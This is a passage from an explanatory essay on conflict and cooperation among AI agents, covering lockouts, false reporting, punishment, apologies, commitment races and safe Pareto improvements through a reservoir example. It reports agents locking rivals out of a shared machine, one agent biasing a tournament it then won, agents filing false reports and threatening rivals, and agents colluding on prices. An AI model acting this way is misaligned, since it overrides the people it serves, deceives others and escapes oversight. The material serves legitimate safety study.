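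Anthropic counted a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The agents reached truces after they recognized that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. In many of these runs, they left apologies alongside their code, removed their hostile software, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

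The 98% figure understates how forcefully Mythos 5 acted. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force through a lockout, then reversed it and agreed to a truce. One Mythos Preview agent called such a lockout "very aggressive" but weighed it against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster.

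In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle the conflict with a tournament that compared the program's performance in each language. The agent responsible for the Rust version helped bias the contest by looking for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. It won, and the other two agents ended the conflict by handing over the program and abandoning their assigned tasks.

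### Copies that make the same mistake

Anthropic also found that copies of a model tend to act alike even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on one strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings.

Agents can escalate without being hostile, which is a particular hazard for a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent wrote software that requested a turn about 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Requesting more often helps a single agent, but when every agent does it, the requests use up the resource.

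Correlated mistakes also weaken review. Suppose three controllers vote on whether each alarm at the reservoir is real, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the controllers are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than a single controller.

Reviewers can also reach the wrong verdict when each has different information. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents so that the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer, while the facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If only one reviewer had the gauge reading that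 cleared an operator, most of these groups would probably have found the operator at fault.

Newer models were better at noticing when a source was lying. In one test, agents had four informants, one of which sometimes gave false reports, and nobody had warned them that an informant might be unreliable. Even when the lies were frequent, Mythos 5 made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

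### Reporting rivals to get them removed

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built three simulated environments to study what happens when agents can gain by lying about a rival. In the first, agents advertise products on social media and compete for attention. In the second, chatbot services compete for users. In the third, agents fish a shared lake whose fish population regrows unless they take too much. Each environment has rules adapted from real ones, such as the United Nations code of conduct for responsible fisheries.

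Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and an agent that was removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. Ye and Steinhardt produced the bad agents in two ways. They trained some further on harmful material unrelated to the simulations, such as bad advice and insecure code. They gave others no extra training but instructed them to win at all costs, and in some versions also hinted that they should misuse the reporting system or directly ordered them to.

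The simplest rule removed any agent as soon as it was reported. With the retrained agents, this rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot environments. The good agents mostly reported real violations, while the bad ones filed many false reports against competitors. The retraining included nothing about reporting. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate rivals, and a few tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened competitors.

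In the fishery, the retrained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was strategic too. An advertiser benefits when any competitor is removed, even one that follows the rules, but an agent that fishes has a particular reason to remove those that overfish. However, an interest in the shared resource gave only limited protection against false reports. Agents told to win at all costs filed far more of them in the fishery than the retrained agents did, and the fishery collapsed within three rounds because most of its members had been reported and removed.

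A language model labelled which agents had broken the rules, so the counts are only as accurate as its labels. A more expensive model gave the same label to 81–89% of agents, and the comparison showed that the first model tended to miss violations. Some of the agents counted as good may therefore have deserved a report.

### Keeping a record of the accuser

Ye and Steinhardt tried checking each report before acting on it. A very small language model reviewed the accused agent's recent actions and removed the agent only if the violation was clear. This helped, but an agent whose false report was rejected could file another. They then tried removing any agent whose report was rejected. This discouraged abuse, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake or whose correct reports the model had wrongly rejected.

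Their best design gives each agent a reliability score, which sets how much its reports count. If an agent has filed v reports that the reviewer confirmed and f that it rejected, the basic version of the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When it reports another agent, the system adds its score to a suspicion total for the accused, and the reviewer investigates once that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to start an investigation, but less reliable agents have to report several times or find others who agree. After each investigation, the system updates the scores of everyone who contributed and resets the total.

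The weakness is that an agent can mix true reports with false ones. If it files one true report for every two false ones, its score settles at 1/3 and never falls further. The improved version counts the first false report k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times and so on. With k set at 3, an agent that has filed only false reports fares as follows:

| False reports so far | Basic score | Score with growing penalties | True reports needed to get back to 2/3, basic | With growing penalties |
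|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

An honest agent can recover from one mistake, but an agent that keeps filing false reports loses its influence no matter how many true ones it also files. The system never removes an agent for filing a false report. It removes bad agents only when others report them for breaking the rules, so removing them sometimes takes longer.

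In Ye and Steinhardt's main comparison, this design removed half as many good agents as the simplest rule while catching the same share of bad ones. They also scored each rule on how well it separated bad agents from good ones over the whole simulation, with 1 meaning no better than removing agents at random:

| Rule | Marketing, retrained | Chatbots, retrained | Fishery, retrained | Fishery, told to win at all costs |
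|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.81 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| Check, and remove authors of rejected reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 1.62 |
| Basic reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Score with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.91 |

The score with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent. The basic score did much better when retrained agents filed mostly accurate reports in the fishery, and removing agents whose reports were rejected worked best when agents had direct orders to abuse the system. Growing penalties are a sensible default for a designer who doesn't know what kind of cheat to expect.

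The design would work less well with only two operators at the reservoir. An operator that has made two false reports has a score of 0.17, so it would have to report its neighbour four times before anyone investigated. The neighbour could overdraw in the meantime, and there would be no third operator to report it. A larger group has more witnesses, but agents that gain from the same breach may agree not to report it. When Anthropic had agents sell identical goods in competition, the agents began colluding almost at once if they had a private channel, and they matched prices even without one.

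The penalties in this system grow only for the accuser. A first confirmed violation leads to permanent removal, whereas the communities Ostrom studied began with light penalties. Ye and Steinhardt kept removal as the only penalty so that they could compare ways of weighing evidence. They note that a sophisticated cheat might attack the reviewing model itself, which their bad agents did not try.

### Agents that rarely hit back

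Other experiments found much less retaliation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and every token it put into a common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In one condition, agents could then pay one token to take three from another member.

Teo found almost no relationship between how much an agent lost to punishment in one round and how much it punished in the next. If agents retaliated, those that lost more would tend to punish more. The correlation was between −0.13 and 0.12 across six model sizes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

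Punishment didn't support cooperation among the models. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but among the models it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. Part of the reason may be that the agents often punished the wrong members. At three of the six model sizes, members that contributed more received more punishment. At two of those three, this happened even in the first round, when there was nothing to retaliate for. The largest model mostly punished low contributors.

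The result is weak evidence of what current agents would do, because the models came from the older Qwen 2.5 family and had at most 32 billion parameters. Punishers were also anonymous, so an agent couldn't tell which one to retaliate against, whereas if only two operators share a reservoir, each always knows who punished it.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents reward one another as well as punish. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy chose whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Several models kept contributions high while rarely punishing. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20 and punished about once for every 17 rewards. People in the original human experiment punished more often than they rewarded. o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, contributed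 5.4 tokens on average, and in 69% of its decisions it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less.

Rewards give agents no penalty to retaliate against, which makes them attractive where false alarms are common. In this game, though, each agent received a separate budget of 20 tokens a round for rewards and punishments, which made rewarding others easier. The experimenters also shuffled the agents' identities every round, so again no agent could pursue a particular rival from one round to the next.

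Agents may also be reluctant to write punishment into their own rules. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents propose rules and vote on them. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. The groups preferred minimum contributions and general appeals to fairness, and didn't say how anyone would enforce them. However, paid punishment was possible in only one of the three environments, so the finding rests on ten of the runs.

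When Niranjani and colleagues instead used a computer search to find rules that worked well, the search produced "contribute 10 tokens each round" and a one-token punishment for members that didn't. These rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combined productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for the rules the agents had voted for. The experimenters then changed the game so that the pot shrank and contributing destroyed value. The punishing rules still forced everyone to contribute and now scored worst, at 0.48, compared with 0.54 for the agents' own rules and 0.51 for no rules. An operator would make the same mistake if it kept punishing its neighbour under a quota that no longer made sense.

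One test did show retaliation followed by forgiveness. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents play a game in which two firms choose how much to produce, and a larger total lowers the price for both. If one firm produces 5 units, the other earns the most by also producing 5, but both earn more if each produces 3.75. Two agents reduced their output to 3.75 units each within five rounds without communicating.

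In round 6, the experimenters forced one side's output up to 5.625 units. The other side responded by producing 5 units, slightly more than the 4.69 that would have earned it the most that round, so it gave up a little profit to punish the first side. In round 7, the experimenters cut the first side's output to 2.5, and the other side immediately went back to 3.75. This is close to the contrite pattern described earlier.

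But Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a single run, in which the experimenters controlled the side that made amends. In the companion game, agents were prompted to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one, so the models may have been following that advice. It is also unknown what would have happened if the offender had gone straight back to 3.75 without making up for its breach.

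### Saying sorry and paying for it

*From Apology to Action* (2026), by Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, examines whether agents make amends without being forced to. They told pairs of agents how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone, let each decide whether to apologize, showed each the other's message, and then had both choose their next move. Both agents in a pair were copies of the same model.

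In one version of the experiment, an agent that apologized could also compensate the other. Payoffs were penalties, so an agent that had defected alone had a penalty of 0 and its victim had 10. Compensation moved points from the victim to the offender, and a transfer of 5 would leave them even. After one side had defected alone, the four models behaved as follows:

| Model | Offender paid compensation | Average payment | Both cooperated after a payment |
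|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

The agents chose whether to pay, so the table can't show that payment caused cooperation. With Claude, cooperation was more common after unpaid apologies than after paid ones, with both sides cooperating after 9 of the 16 unpaid apologies. GPT-5.5 almost always paid, which leaves only one unpaid case for comparison.

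Ufeoshi and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as the successful outcome, which may be too strict. In 17 of Mistral's 30 cases, the offender cooperated while the victim defected. Under contrite tit for tat, the offender should accept this kind of one-round punishment. The same thing often happened when apologies were free. After defecting alone and apologizing, Gemini cooperated 99% of the time, but its victim did so only 46% of the time. The experiment stopped after that one move, so nobody knows whether these victims would have resumed cooperating or gone on defecting.

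An apology was also poor evidence of who had done wrong. Mistral apologized in every case where it had cooperated and its partner had defected. When it had no information about earlier rounds and couldn't pay compensation, both agents apologized in all 30 of these cases, and then both defected. A reviewer that treated an apology as a confession would have blamed the victim as well as the offender. Some messages were confused, such as one where Claude proposed that both sides cooperate but named the option that meant defecting.

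### What might explain the differences

The results clearly depend on the model. Anthropic gave every model the same task and four hours, yet Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce and Opus 4.6 mostly did not. The apology experiment gave four models the same instructions and got very different results. In both cases, though, each model interacted only with copies of itself. A Mistral agent that always paid compensation might do well with a more forgiving partner, and a model that reaches truces with its copies might not reach them with a different model.

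The task matters too, since the same retrained agents lied about rivals in the marketing environment but reported mostly accurately in the fishery. The rules also determine what revenge is possible. Teo's agents couldn't identify which member had punished them, whereas Anthropic's had enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out.

Communication seems to help, but perhaps not for the obvious reason. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had agents choose between attacking and waiting, with the outcomes ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. The first attack ended the game. Four models played 80 games in each condition:

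| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, no known end | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, no known end | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 100% |

In the two conditions with two agents and no known end, nearly all the attacks came in the first period. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, so most of the difference between the conditions can't be due to anything the other side wrote. Agents that could send messages may have held back because they expected to be able to talk later, or because writing a peaceful message made them more likely to act on it. Reservoir operators could therefore benefit from setting up a channel between the controllers before the first dispute, even if the controllers rarely use it.

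Chupilkin's agents also show that conflict can start without a false alarm. Many attacked because they expected to be attacked, and since the first attack ended the game, no attacker could discover that it had been wrong or make amends.

The most promising explanation for the truces in Anthropic's study is that the agents learned their rivals' goals, because they stopped fighting after they understood that their rivals had conflicting instructions. But Anthropic did not compare runs in which the agents knew this from the start with runs in which they had to work it out. The models that reached truces may have been better at guessing what others wanted, or more willing to abandon a task. Telling every agent the others' instructions at the start would help distinguish these explanations, and it would be an easy precaution in any system where agents share a machine.

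None of these experiments reproduced the reservoir problem, in which two agents that know each other have agreed on a penalty and one receives a false reading. The experiment by Yao and colleagues came closest, but its offender had actually overproduced, and the experimenters made it repair the damage.

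## When both sides commit to incompatible demands

Two operators can end up fighting even if every gauge works and neither has broken the agreement. Suppose a wet winter leaves extra water in the reservoir, worth a total of 10, and the agreement doesn't say who gets it. The first operator has committed to taking at least 50% of it, and the second at least 70%. If neither gives way, each blocks the other's intake, both damage their equipment, and each ends up with −2.

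| First operator's earnings, then second's | Second settles for 50% | Second holds out for 70% |
|---|---|---|
| First holds out for 50% | 5, 5 | −2, −2 |
| First settles for 30% | 4, 6 | 3, 7 |

If both settle, a fifth of the water is left over and they split it evenly.

The two demands come from *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), and the payoffs are only illustrative. The model has two phases, separated by the time T when both agents first know which program the other has committed to. After T, the programs bargain, and each reports what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail. They either agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones and carry out their fallback plans.

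At any moment before T, an agent can do one of three things. It can commit to a constraint on its program, such as never accepting less than 50%. It can open or close a channel through which it would learn of the other agent's commitments. Or it can prepare, for instance by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. The program can be conditional. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree.

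### Why each side wants to be first

If the first operator learns that the second has locked in 70%, it does better by accepting 3 than by fighting and getting −2. If the second learns that the first has locked in 50%, it accepts 5. Each operator therefore earns 2 more by committing first than by committing second.

The danger comes from the delay before the other side can verify a commitment. Suppose the second operator expects the first to commit if it waits, which would leave it with 5. Let p be the chance that the first sees a commitment to 70% in time to give way. Locking in 70% now is better than waiting if

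7p − 2(1 − p) > 5,

which means p > 7/9. By the same reasoning, the first operator should lock in 50% if its chance of being seen in time is above 5/7. If both put that chance at 80%, both lock in, and they fight. At least one of them has misjudged the other, but DiGiovanni's model allows for this. It doesn't assume that the agents' beliefs are accurate or that they reach a Nash equilibrium.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that incompatible commitments are a general hazard for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who might give in, and will give in to any credible threat, however the threat came about. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do. Who is first depends on what each side has learned, so an agent that correctly predicts a rival's commitment is in the same position as one that has seen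 it.

Even agents that only want to resist bullying can lock themselves into a war. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing unfair demands but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the second operator can use only half of the extra water, and gains are measured from getting none of it. The Nash solution gives each operator 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 6.67 and the second 3.33. If each has adopted the standard that favours it, their claims add up to 11.67 when only 10 is available, and each regards the other as the bully.

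One objection is that capable agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that they would all gain by thinking longer before they commit, but each gains by committing before it has thought enough. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but people can't bind themselves for life by editing their own code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is large. The argument also depends heavily on agents giving way to any commitment they discover. If an agent reliably refuses to reward commitments made to exploit it, its rivals have little reason to make them.

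### Slowing the race

A conditional program can avoid a clash, but the other side can exploit it. Suppose the first operator's program holds out for 50% but backs down if it finds that the second has locked in more. The second operator would then lock in 70% and collect 7. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that studies conflict between AI systems, points out that agents who foresee this may prefer to stay inflexible.

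A commitment to fight could depend on how the other side arrived at its demand. One operator's program could split the water evenly with any program that would do the same, and fight any program that committed to taking more than half without first checking the other side's program. This removes the reason to rush to commit first, provided the second operator reads the first operator's program before committing.

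The first operator could also block information about the second operator's commitments until it is ready to publish such a program. A commitment to 70% can't make the first operator give way if it doesn't know about the commitment, so the second operator has less reason to make one. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because the second operator might also block information, and the two could then easily lock in incompatible demands.

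It may be safer to commit early to a way of deciding and choose the demand later. DiGiovanni's examples include publishing strong norms of impartial bargaining in a document that others can audit, and handing the decision to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. An operator could announce in January that it will name its share in March, based only on the flow data and both sides' needs. It can then keep learning without letting whoever commits first settle the whole question.

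The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally proposed that an agent make its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw, but kept the narrower claim that a slight overlap between two commitments need not escalate into disaster.

### Keeping the demands but changing the fight

A safe Pareto improvement also limits the damage from a clash without trying to prevent it. It changes how a game is played so that every party does at least as well as it would have otherwise, however the game would have gone. The parties don't have to agree on a fair split or estimate how likely a clash is.

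Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. An unarmed country that faces an armed one loses 5, and the armed one gains 5, so by default both representatives arm. These are the payoffs when both are armed and when neither is:

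| Who demands the desert | Both armed | Neither armed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The improvement works as follows:

1. Each country tells its representative to leave the army at home, on condition that the other country gives the same instruction.
2. It also tells the representative to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3, the same as a war.
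3. The representatives now face the same choice as before, with the same rewards, so they should demand the desert in exactly the same circumstances.
4. If both demand it, the countries get 1 each instead of −3.

The condition in the first step matters because a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion. Programs that read each other's instructions can enforce this condition, as in program equilibrium.

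The method assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. If they play the equilibrium in which each demands the desert a quarter of the time, war breaks out one time in sixteen under the original instructions, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries could adopt the new instructions without knowing these probabilities or average payoffs.

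### Threats against something the target can afford to lose

One side can do something similar alone by using a surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

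The second operator would have lost 4 by carrying out its threat to close the reservoir gate. The first operator's agent could take a threat by the second to burn 4 of its own payoff just as seriously. If that threat fails and the second operator carries it out, the second still ends up with −1, but the first keeps its 3 instead of getting 0. Because the second loses the same amount either way, it has no reason to switch to the harmless threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent respond equally to a surrogate threat that would lose the second operator slightly less, so threatening to burn 3.9 would work as well as threatening to close the gate.

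The agent has to respond in the same way to both threats, and others have to believe that it will. If it shrugs off the burning of money because no real harm follows, a rival will go back to threatening the gate. Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways to build such an agent from a language model, using 101 scenarios with paired threats. One simply explained the surrogate goal in the prompt. Another trained the model on examples. The other two divided the task into three steps, each in a separate context:

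- The model decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
- If so, it translates the threat into the ordinary one it replaces.
- It answers the translated threat without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals.

Training and the three-step method were about equally good at making the model respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, since a message without a surrogate threat goes to the model unchanged. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the agent could only give in or refuse. These tests show how to build the behavior, but an opponent would still need a way to verify it.

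### Programs that renegotiate

Programs can also agree on a less harmful outcome after discovering that their demands clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs of this form:

```
Other program doesn't renegotiate  -> follow the original program
Other program renegotiates         -> predict what the two originals would do
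    Both propose the same improvement  -> carry it out
    Proposals differ                   -> follow the original program
```

Each operator could put its existing demand inside such a program, so the first would still demand 50% and the second 70%. If these demands clashed, both programs might propose leaving the extra water in the reservoir, which would give each operator a payoff of 0 instead of −2.

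DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an operator never expects to lose by making its program willing to renegotiate, provided the operator believes that nobody will punish this willingness. In other words, it must expect any program that doesn't reach a new deal with its own to respond as it would have to the original version. A new deal then leaves both sides at least as well off as before, and failing to reach one doesn't change the outcome.

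The operators might still disagree about which improvement to adopt. The first might want to replace the fight with an even split, and the second with a split that gives it 70%. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome that is in both.

When both sides have similar beliefs, each is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both a minimum payoff. That minimum is the lowest payoff a side gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Suppose two assistants are scheduling a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite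 slot, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Each employer gets at least 1 in every efficient outcome, so both are guaranteed at least 1, which is what the third slot gives them.

Accepting an outcome that gives the other side no more than it would get by conceding doesn't reward it for holding out, but a more generous offer might, so the guarantee stops there. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that even many rounds of renegotiation don't guarantee a much better outcome. If each side expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, both make tiny offers until then and finish barely above the minimum.

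In the dispute over the extra water, an efficient split can give one operator everything, so the guaranteed minimum is 0. That is better than −2 but no better than conceding all the water. In the original quota game, the guarantee is worthless because one efficient outcome gives a compliant operator 0 while the other overdraws, and mutual overdrawing already gives each operator 1.

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several gaps in this theory. The proof assumes that the agents choose their programs independently, although in a commitment race each tries to influence the other. It also assumes that each can verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances. One version of the program offers its fallback even to an opponent that bargains harder because the fallback exists. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but the researchers still have to confirm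 formally that it works.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Verifying what goal an agent is pursuing is hard, and harder still if people make the decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore study promises that an observer can check by watching what the parties do. The simplest is a promise not to take certain actions. Determining whether a game has a safe improvement of this kind is, in general, computationally hard.

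Another approach uses a token game, in which the parties first agree on a real action for each combination of moves. They then announce their moves, which have no effect of their own, and carry out the matching action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe two countries that dispute a newly ice-free seaway, which each can claim with an announcement or with its navy.

| What the countries choose | Ordinary game | Token game |
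|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the countries have the same incentives as before. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last row, but their formula gives −4.) The gains come from outcomes that the countries would never reach by default. For instance, if one country takes the whole seaway unopposed, the payoffs are 8 and −1, a larger total than in any row of the ordinary game. When only the first country has "sent its navy" in the token game, a public lottery gives the whole seaway to the first country with probability 2/3 and to the second otherwise, for average payoffs of 5 and 2.

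To give both sides −4 after a clash in the token game, the countries still have to fight the real naval battle half the time. If they could reveal what each would have done by default, they could promise a real action for each default outcome without preserving the game's structure. A safe improvement would then exist whenever default play might waste something.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) measures how often such methods help. In 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs, token games alone made a safe improvement possible 9% of the time. Letting the players also promise each other payments raised this to 46%. But in 71% of the games that could be improved with payments, only one player could gain. Both could gain in about 8% of all games without payments and 13% with them. Random payoffs don't resemble real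 disputes, so these figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often operators could use one.

Payments between the operators wouldn't help with the extra water. Three of the four outcomes already use its full value of 10, so neither operator can gain in those outcomes unless the other loses. Improving only the fourth outcome, the fight, would change the operators' reasons for holding out.

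Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose involving an outsider. The operators agree to share the water peacefully even if both hold out, but in that case they must pay 14 to whoever owns a contract that they sell beforehand. The water is worth 10, so they end up with −4 in total, the same as after the fight, but without the damage. A buyer who thinks there is a 5% chance that both will hold out should pay up to 0.7 for the contract. At that price, each operator gains 0.35 whatever happens. The operators must not make other commitments before the sale, because a promise to hold out would raise the price. They also should not see the price until they have chosen, so that neither can infer from it what the buyer expects.

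### Whether a cheaper fight invites bolder demands

The main objection to this is that people take more risks when they expect to be spared the consequences. The extra water example shows how serious this can be. In one equilibrium, both operators choose at random. The first holds out one time in eight and the second one time in six, so they fight one time in 48. The first earns 3.83 on average and the second 5.88.

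Suppose both operators learn that they would now lose only the extra water in a fight, so that each gets 0 instead of −2. In the corresponding equilibrium, the first holds out one time in six and the second one time in four. They fight twice as often, and their average earnings fall to 3.75 and 5.83, even though each fight is less destructive. If they had held out only as often as before, each would have gained about 0.04.

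A safe Pareto improvement therefore depends on both sides keeping their demands the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two tests. An agent meets the first, participation independence, if it demands the same amount whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement, so the other side can't weaken its own position by joining. An agent meets the second, foreknowledge independence, if it demands what it would have demanded had it known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part.

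An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it demands 60% whether or not its neighbour takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known that the neighbour wouldn't. It raised its demand because it hoped that any fight would be less damaging. If the neighbour then refuses to take part, the two agents are more likely to have a real fight than if nobody had thought of the improvement. Researchers disagree about whether the second test is necessary, but this example is a good reason to include it.

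If an operator gives its agent a surrogate goal first and then lets the agent set the demands, the agent has something to lose from every threat and will bargain carefully. If the operator sets the demands itself, knowing that the surrogate goal will protect it, the operator has nothing to lose and may ask for too much. Surrogate goals therefore probably have to come before other bargaining commitments, which is difficult when everyone is trying to commit first.

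An operator that sees that its neighbour uses safe improvements, but not the exact terms, might take this as a sign of softness and demand more. The belief that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate would then be wrong.

### A disputed breach at the reservoir

Applying the method to the penalty for a breach would be a mistake, because a safe Pareto improvement makes every outcome at least as good for both sides, including the one meant to deter cheating. Under the earlier penalty, both operators overdraw for two seasons and earn 1 a season. If they replaced it with something worth 2 a season, the expected loss from a breach would fall from 2.9 to about 1.4, less than the 2 an operator gains by breaching.

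The operators can safely apply it to the fight over whether a penalty is due. Suppose the second operator's gauge shows that the first overdrew, but the first denies it. The agreed penalty is a season in which the first keeps to the quota while the second draws extra. The second operator's program is committed to enforcing the penalty, and the first's is committed to rejecting false accusations. If neither gives way, they block each other's intakes, as in the dispute over the extra water.

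| First operator's earnings, then second's | Second insists | Second drops the claim |
|---|---|---|
| First accepts penance | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| First refuses | −2, −2 | 3, 3 |

The worst efficient outcome gives the first operator 0 and the second 3. The operators can produce these payoffs without a fight if both keep to the quota and the first hands its season's earnings of 3 to the executor. Neither does better than it would have by conceding, so a guilty operator can't escape its penalty by disputing it.

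However, neither operator does worse under the fallback than by conceding, so both might as well hold out every time. Charging each side 0.5 for an unresolved dispute would restore a reason to concede. The fallback would then be worth −0.5 to the first operator and 2.5 to the second, still far better than −2 each.

The executor could also hold the 3 while a reviewer examines the raw gauge readings, and refund it if the reviewer clears the first operator. The reviewer described earlier cancels 80% of false alarms and 10% of true ones, so an innocent operator that refuses penance expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.9. A guilty one expects 0.1 × 3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it does better to accept penance and earn 0. The second operator also no longer has a reason to tamper with the gauge, because an innocent neighbour will refuse penance and leave it with 2.5 instead of 3. The refund is not strictly a safe Pareto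 improvement, because the second operator gives up the 5 it might have collected from an innocent neighbour that gave in.

An observer can check every part of this arrangement from the meters and the executor's account, without knowing either program's goals. The operators should adopt it before either program commits to a policy for disputes, and each should deposit 3.5 at the start of the season so that neither can refuse to pay once a dispute begins.

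## Machine enforcement of agreements between states

Deposits work at the reservoir because neither operator can take its money back by force, as countries often can. If two countries shared the reservoir and one lost its deposit, it could send soldiers to the pumps, and no higher authority would stop it. An agreement between them has to be worth more to each country than fighting, when they sign it and in every later year.

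### Why countries fight when a deal would cost less

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that war is costly. Suppose two countries both want a year's water, worth 10. The first country would win a war for all of it 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 1. War is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the first country and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the second. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gave the first country between 5 and 7.

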